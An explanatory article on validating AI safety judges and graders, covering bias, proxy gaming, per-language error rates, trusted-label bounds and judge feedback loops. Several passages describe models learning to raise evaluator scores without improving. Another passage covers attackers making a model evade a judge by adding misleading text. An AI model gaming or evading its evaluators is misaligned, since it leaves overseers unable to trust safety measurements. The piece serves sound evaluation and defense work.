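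A judge's scores can also depend on what its instructions say about the consequences of those scores. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three judges the same 1,520 responses and changed only the sentence describing the consequences. Judges became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the model being retrained or shut down. At most, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%. The researchers conclude that inspecting a judge's written reasoning is not enough to detect this bias. A developer with a 2% limit should therefore keep the limit and its consequences out of the judge's prompt, or at least test the judge with and without them.

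Stress tests can also help detect proxy gaming, in which a model trained on an evaluator's scores learns to raise them without getting better. *Detecting proxy gaming in RL and LLM alignment via evaluator stress tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that, according to Afrin and Shihab, tests whether the scores of reward models and judges stay the same under changes that should not affect them. Suppose a model's average score rises from 0.70 to 0.85 during training. To test the gain, the team could convert the old and new answers to the same plain format and score them again. If the gain disappears, the model has probably learned formatting that the judge scores highly.

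A judge that marks everything safe would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same, so a team also needs tests in which the verdict should change, such as the label flip.

### Scores by topic and language

An overall flag rate can hide a group in which the judge barely works. Suppose the judge flags 594 of 9,000 English outputs and 6 of 1,000 Korean outputs. The overall rate of 6% is compatible with a specificity of 0.95, but the Korean rate of 0.6% is too low, because a judge with that specificity would flag about 50 of the 1,000 Korean outputs even if all of them were harmless.

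The development error rates therefore don't hold for Korean, although the flag rates don't show why. The judge may raise fewer false alarms in Korean, or it may miss harmful outputs. If it catches only 5% of harmful Korean outputs, as many as 12% of all Korean outputs could be harmful.

It makes more sense to compare each topic with its own past rate than with other topics, because rates can differ between topics without indicating a fault. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, for example, the graders used by Williams and colleagues found 3.7 cases of unsafe self-harm assistance per 100,000 turns and 110 of disallowed sexual content. A team that tests 20 topics in five languages at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms.

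If the judge misses half the harms in every group, the groups will all look normal. The comparison also depends on choosing the right groups. Grouping by topic or language could miss an attack that works through an unusual format, because the attack could be spread thinly across all of them.

### Holding back deployment data

Adaptation can overfit to the particular outputs used for it. To detect this, a team can adapt the judge on one part of the deployment data and apply it to another. If the adapted judge flags 3% of the first part and 6% of the second, the adaptation doesn't fully generalize even to data from the same source. Each user's conversations should stay in one part, because near-copies in both parts would hide the overfitting.

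A false assumption about the shift affects the estimates from both parts. If the cause were covariate shift, for example, the EM correction would produce the same error in each part, so close agreement between the two would only show that the wrong estimate is stable.

Labels used for checking should also not be used to adapt the evaluator or choose between methods. In the transfers by Afrin and Shihab, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect of recalibration when the two were measured on separate labels. The correlation would have been 0.44 if they had shared labels.

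### What a few trusted labels buy

Labels from deployment can replace the assumed range of error rates. Suppose the developer labels all 600 flagged outputs and finds that 106 are harmful. The 2% limit allows 200 harmful outputs in the batch, so the model is within the limit if no more than 94 (1%) of the 9,400 unflagged outputs are harmful.

The developer then labels 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and finds no harm. If 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share is therefore just under 1%, and the batch narrowly passes. This conclusion needs no assumption about the type of shift or the judge's error rates.

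Passing this check depends partly on luck. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, it has missed about 12 harms, and there is a 32% chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them. One harm in the sample raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the batch fails. To pass with one harm, the developer would need about 470 labels. It should choose the sample size in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

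The judge saves few labels in this example. If the developer labelled 1,000 random outputs without the judge and found 12 harmful, the upper bound would be 1.9%, which also passes. However, the 900 labels chosen with the judge's help give the developer 106 harmful outputs to study instead of 12.

Rarer harms are much harder to check for. To show that no more than 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs is harmful, the developer would have to label about 30,000 of them without finding any harm. At 3.7 cases per 100,000 turns, the graders would flag about 26 cases of unsafe self-harm assistance in a sample of 700,000. A person could read all 26 in an afternoon, and this would be worth doing, because a grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 25,000 would produce about that many flags even if no reply were harmful. Missed cases are harder to find. If the graders had missed another 26, a random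 sample of 300 unflagged replies would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

A team can improve its chances of finding missed harms by sampling some unflagged outputs more often, such as those that came close to being flagged, and weighting each label by one divided by the output's chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for finding rare failures. This sampling helps when the judge gave the missed harms borderline scores, but much less when it scored them as clearly safe.

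The labels may also be wrong. If human raters miss a fifth of the harms in what they review, an upper bound of 1% should be 1.25%.

### When the evaluated model shapes its own judge

The unlabelled outputs used for adaptation often come from the model under evaluation. Patterns in those outputs can then unintentionally change the judge meant to measure that model.

The simplest case is a threshold that moves with the data. Suppose a judge flagged 6% of outputs in development, so a team adapts it to always flag the 6% of deployment outputs with the highest harm scores. If the true rate of harm doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%, the judge still flags 6%.

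Self-training can change the judge more slowly. For example, a new model might end its harmful answers with a safety warning, and the judge might wrongly pass 40% of them. If the team retrains the judge on its own verdicts, those answers become examples of harmless text. The judge is then likely to pass more of them, and the reported rate of harm falls although the model hasn't changed. An attacker could exploit this. Eiras and colleagues consider attackers who fine-tune a model to evade a judge or prompt the model to add misleading text to its answers, and adaptation could teach the judge to accept such text.

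The loop is tighter when the model also trains on the evaluator's scores, as in Wu and Choudhury's experiment with XSTest prompts.

One way to look for feedback is to adapt two copies of the judge, one on the evaluated model's outputs and the other on outputs from several other models. If the first copy flags 6% of the evaluated model's outputs and the second flags 9% of the same outputs, the source of the adaptation data affects the score. The comparison doesn't show which copy is right, since the first may have learned to recognise the model's harmless habits. Labelling the outputs on which the copies disagree would help to show which is more accurate.

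Freezing the judge before it receives the new model's outputs prevents the loop. Williams and colleagues fix their grader prompts before making their forecasts, but their grader belongs to the same GPT-5 series as the models it grades, and freezing it can't remove blind spots they already share.

### How OpenAI validates its production graders

OpenAI has used simulated deployments, described in the first section, in a model release. Its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a pilot based on recent GPT-5.2 conversations.

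Williams and colleagues give more detail on the method but little on the graders. They say they reused graders "previously validated for OpenAI system cards" and cite the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. They report no sensitivity or specificity for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so a reader can't use the method in the example above to put a range around the published rates.

The researchers checked the forecasts much more closely, but none of these checks tested the graders themselves. They registered their hypotheses in advance and froze the main forecasts before looking at the production results. They also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, which separates errors caused by the simulated environment from those caused by changes in what users ask. With a perfect simulation, the largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

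One experiment did vary what the graders could see. On public conversations from the WildChat data set, the forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the graders could see the model's reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reference rates again came from graders rather than people.

The ChatGPT studies also exclude business (Enterprise) accounts, the API, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. A limit on harm across all of a model's outputs would need separate evidence for these uses. The rates of many misbehaviours varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but it is still a reason not to rely on labels from a single week.

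Evidence from users' responses depends less on a fixed list of harms. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from these responses. A user who complains that the model never ran the search it described may expose a problem that no grader covers. Someone who asked for harmful instructions and received them has no reason to complain, so this method is better suited to finding deception and poor work than misuse.

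### Can a check without labels clear a system?

Afrin and Shihab write of their own certificate, which uses some labels, that "non-rejection is not approval". This caution applies even more to checks that use no labels, because such a check that clears one deployment must also clear any other with the same unlabelled data, however harmful its outputs are.

The case against a blanket rule is that passing a good check is still evidence that a judge is reliable. Suppose a team believes there is a 20% chance that its judge has become unreliable, and it uses a check that flags 80% of unreliable judges and 10% of reliable ones. If the judge passes, the chance that it is unreliable falls to about 5%. Ignoring this evidence would be odd, particularly when the team has to make a decision before labels arrive.

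The 80% detection rate is the weak point, because a team can measure it only on failures it already knows about, such as planted harms or past incidents. If the judge has failed in a way that leaves the check's inputs unchanged, the check will raise an alarm no more often than it would for a reliable judge, so passing it leaves the chance of failure at 20%. Passing more checks that miss the same failure doesn't lower that chance either.

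A team with outside knowledge about the shift can sometimes rely on an adapted score without new labels. For example, a company might move a group of customers from one product to another that uses the same model and settings, having already labelled a random sample of their outputs. It may have good reason to believe that only the mix of customers has changed, in which case reweighting the old labels could justify a decision. The justification comes from the old labels and from knowing how the change happened, and the unlabelled data supply only the new mix.

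The developer with the 2% limit can reasonably use a pass on label-free checks to decide which outputs to label first and how soon to repeat an audit, but not to conclude that the true rate is below 2%. If a check raises an alarm, the usual response is to label more outputs, so a false alarm wastes only some labelling time. If the possible harm is severe, the developer may also want to restrict the model until the labels arrive.
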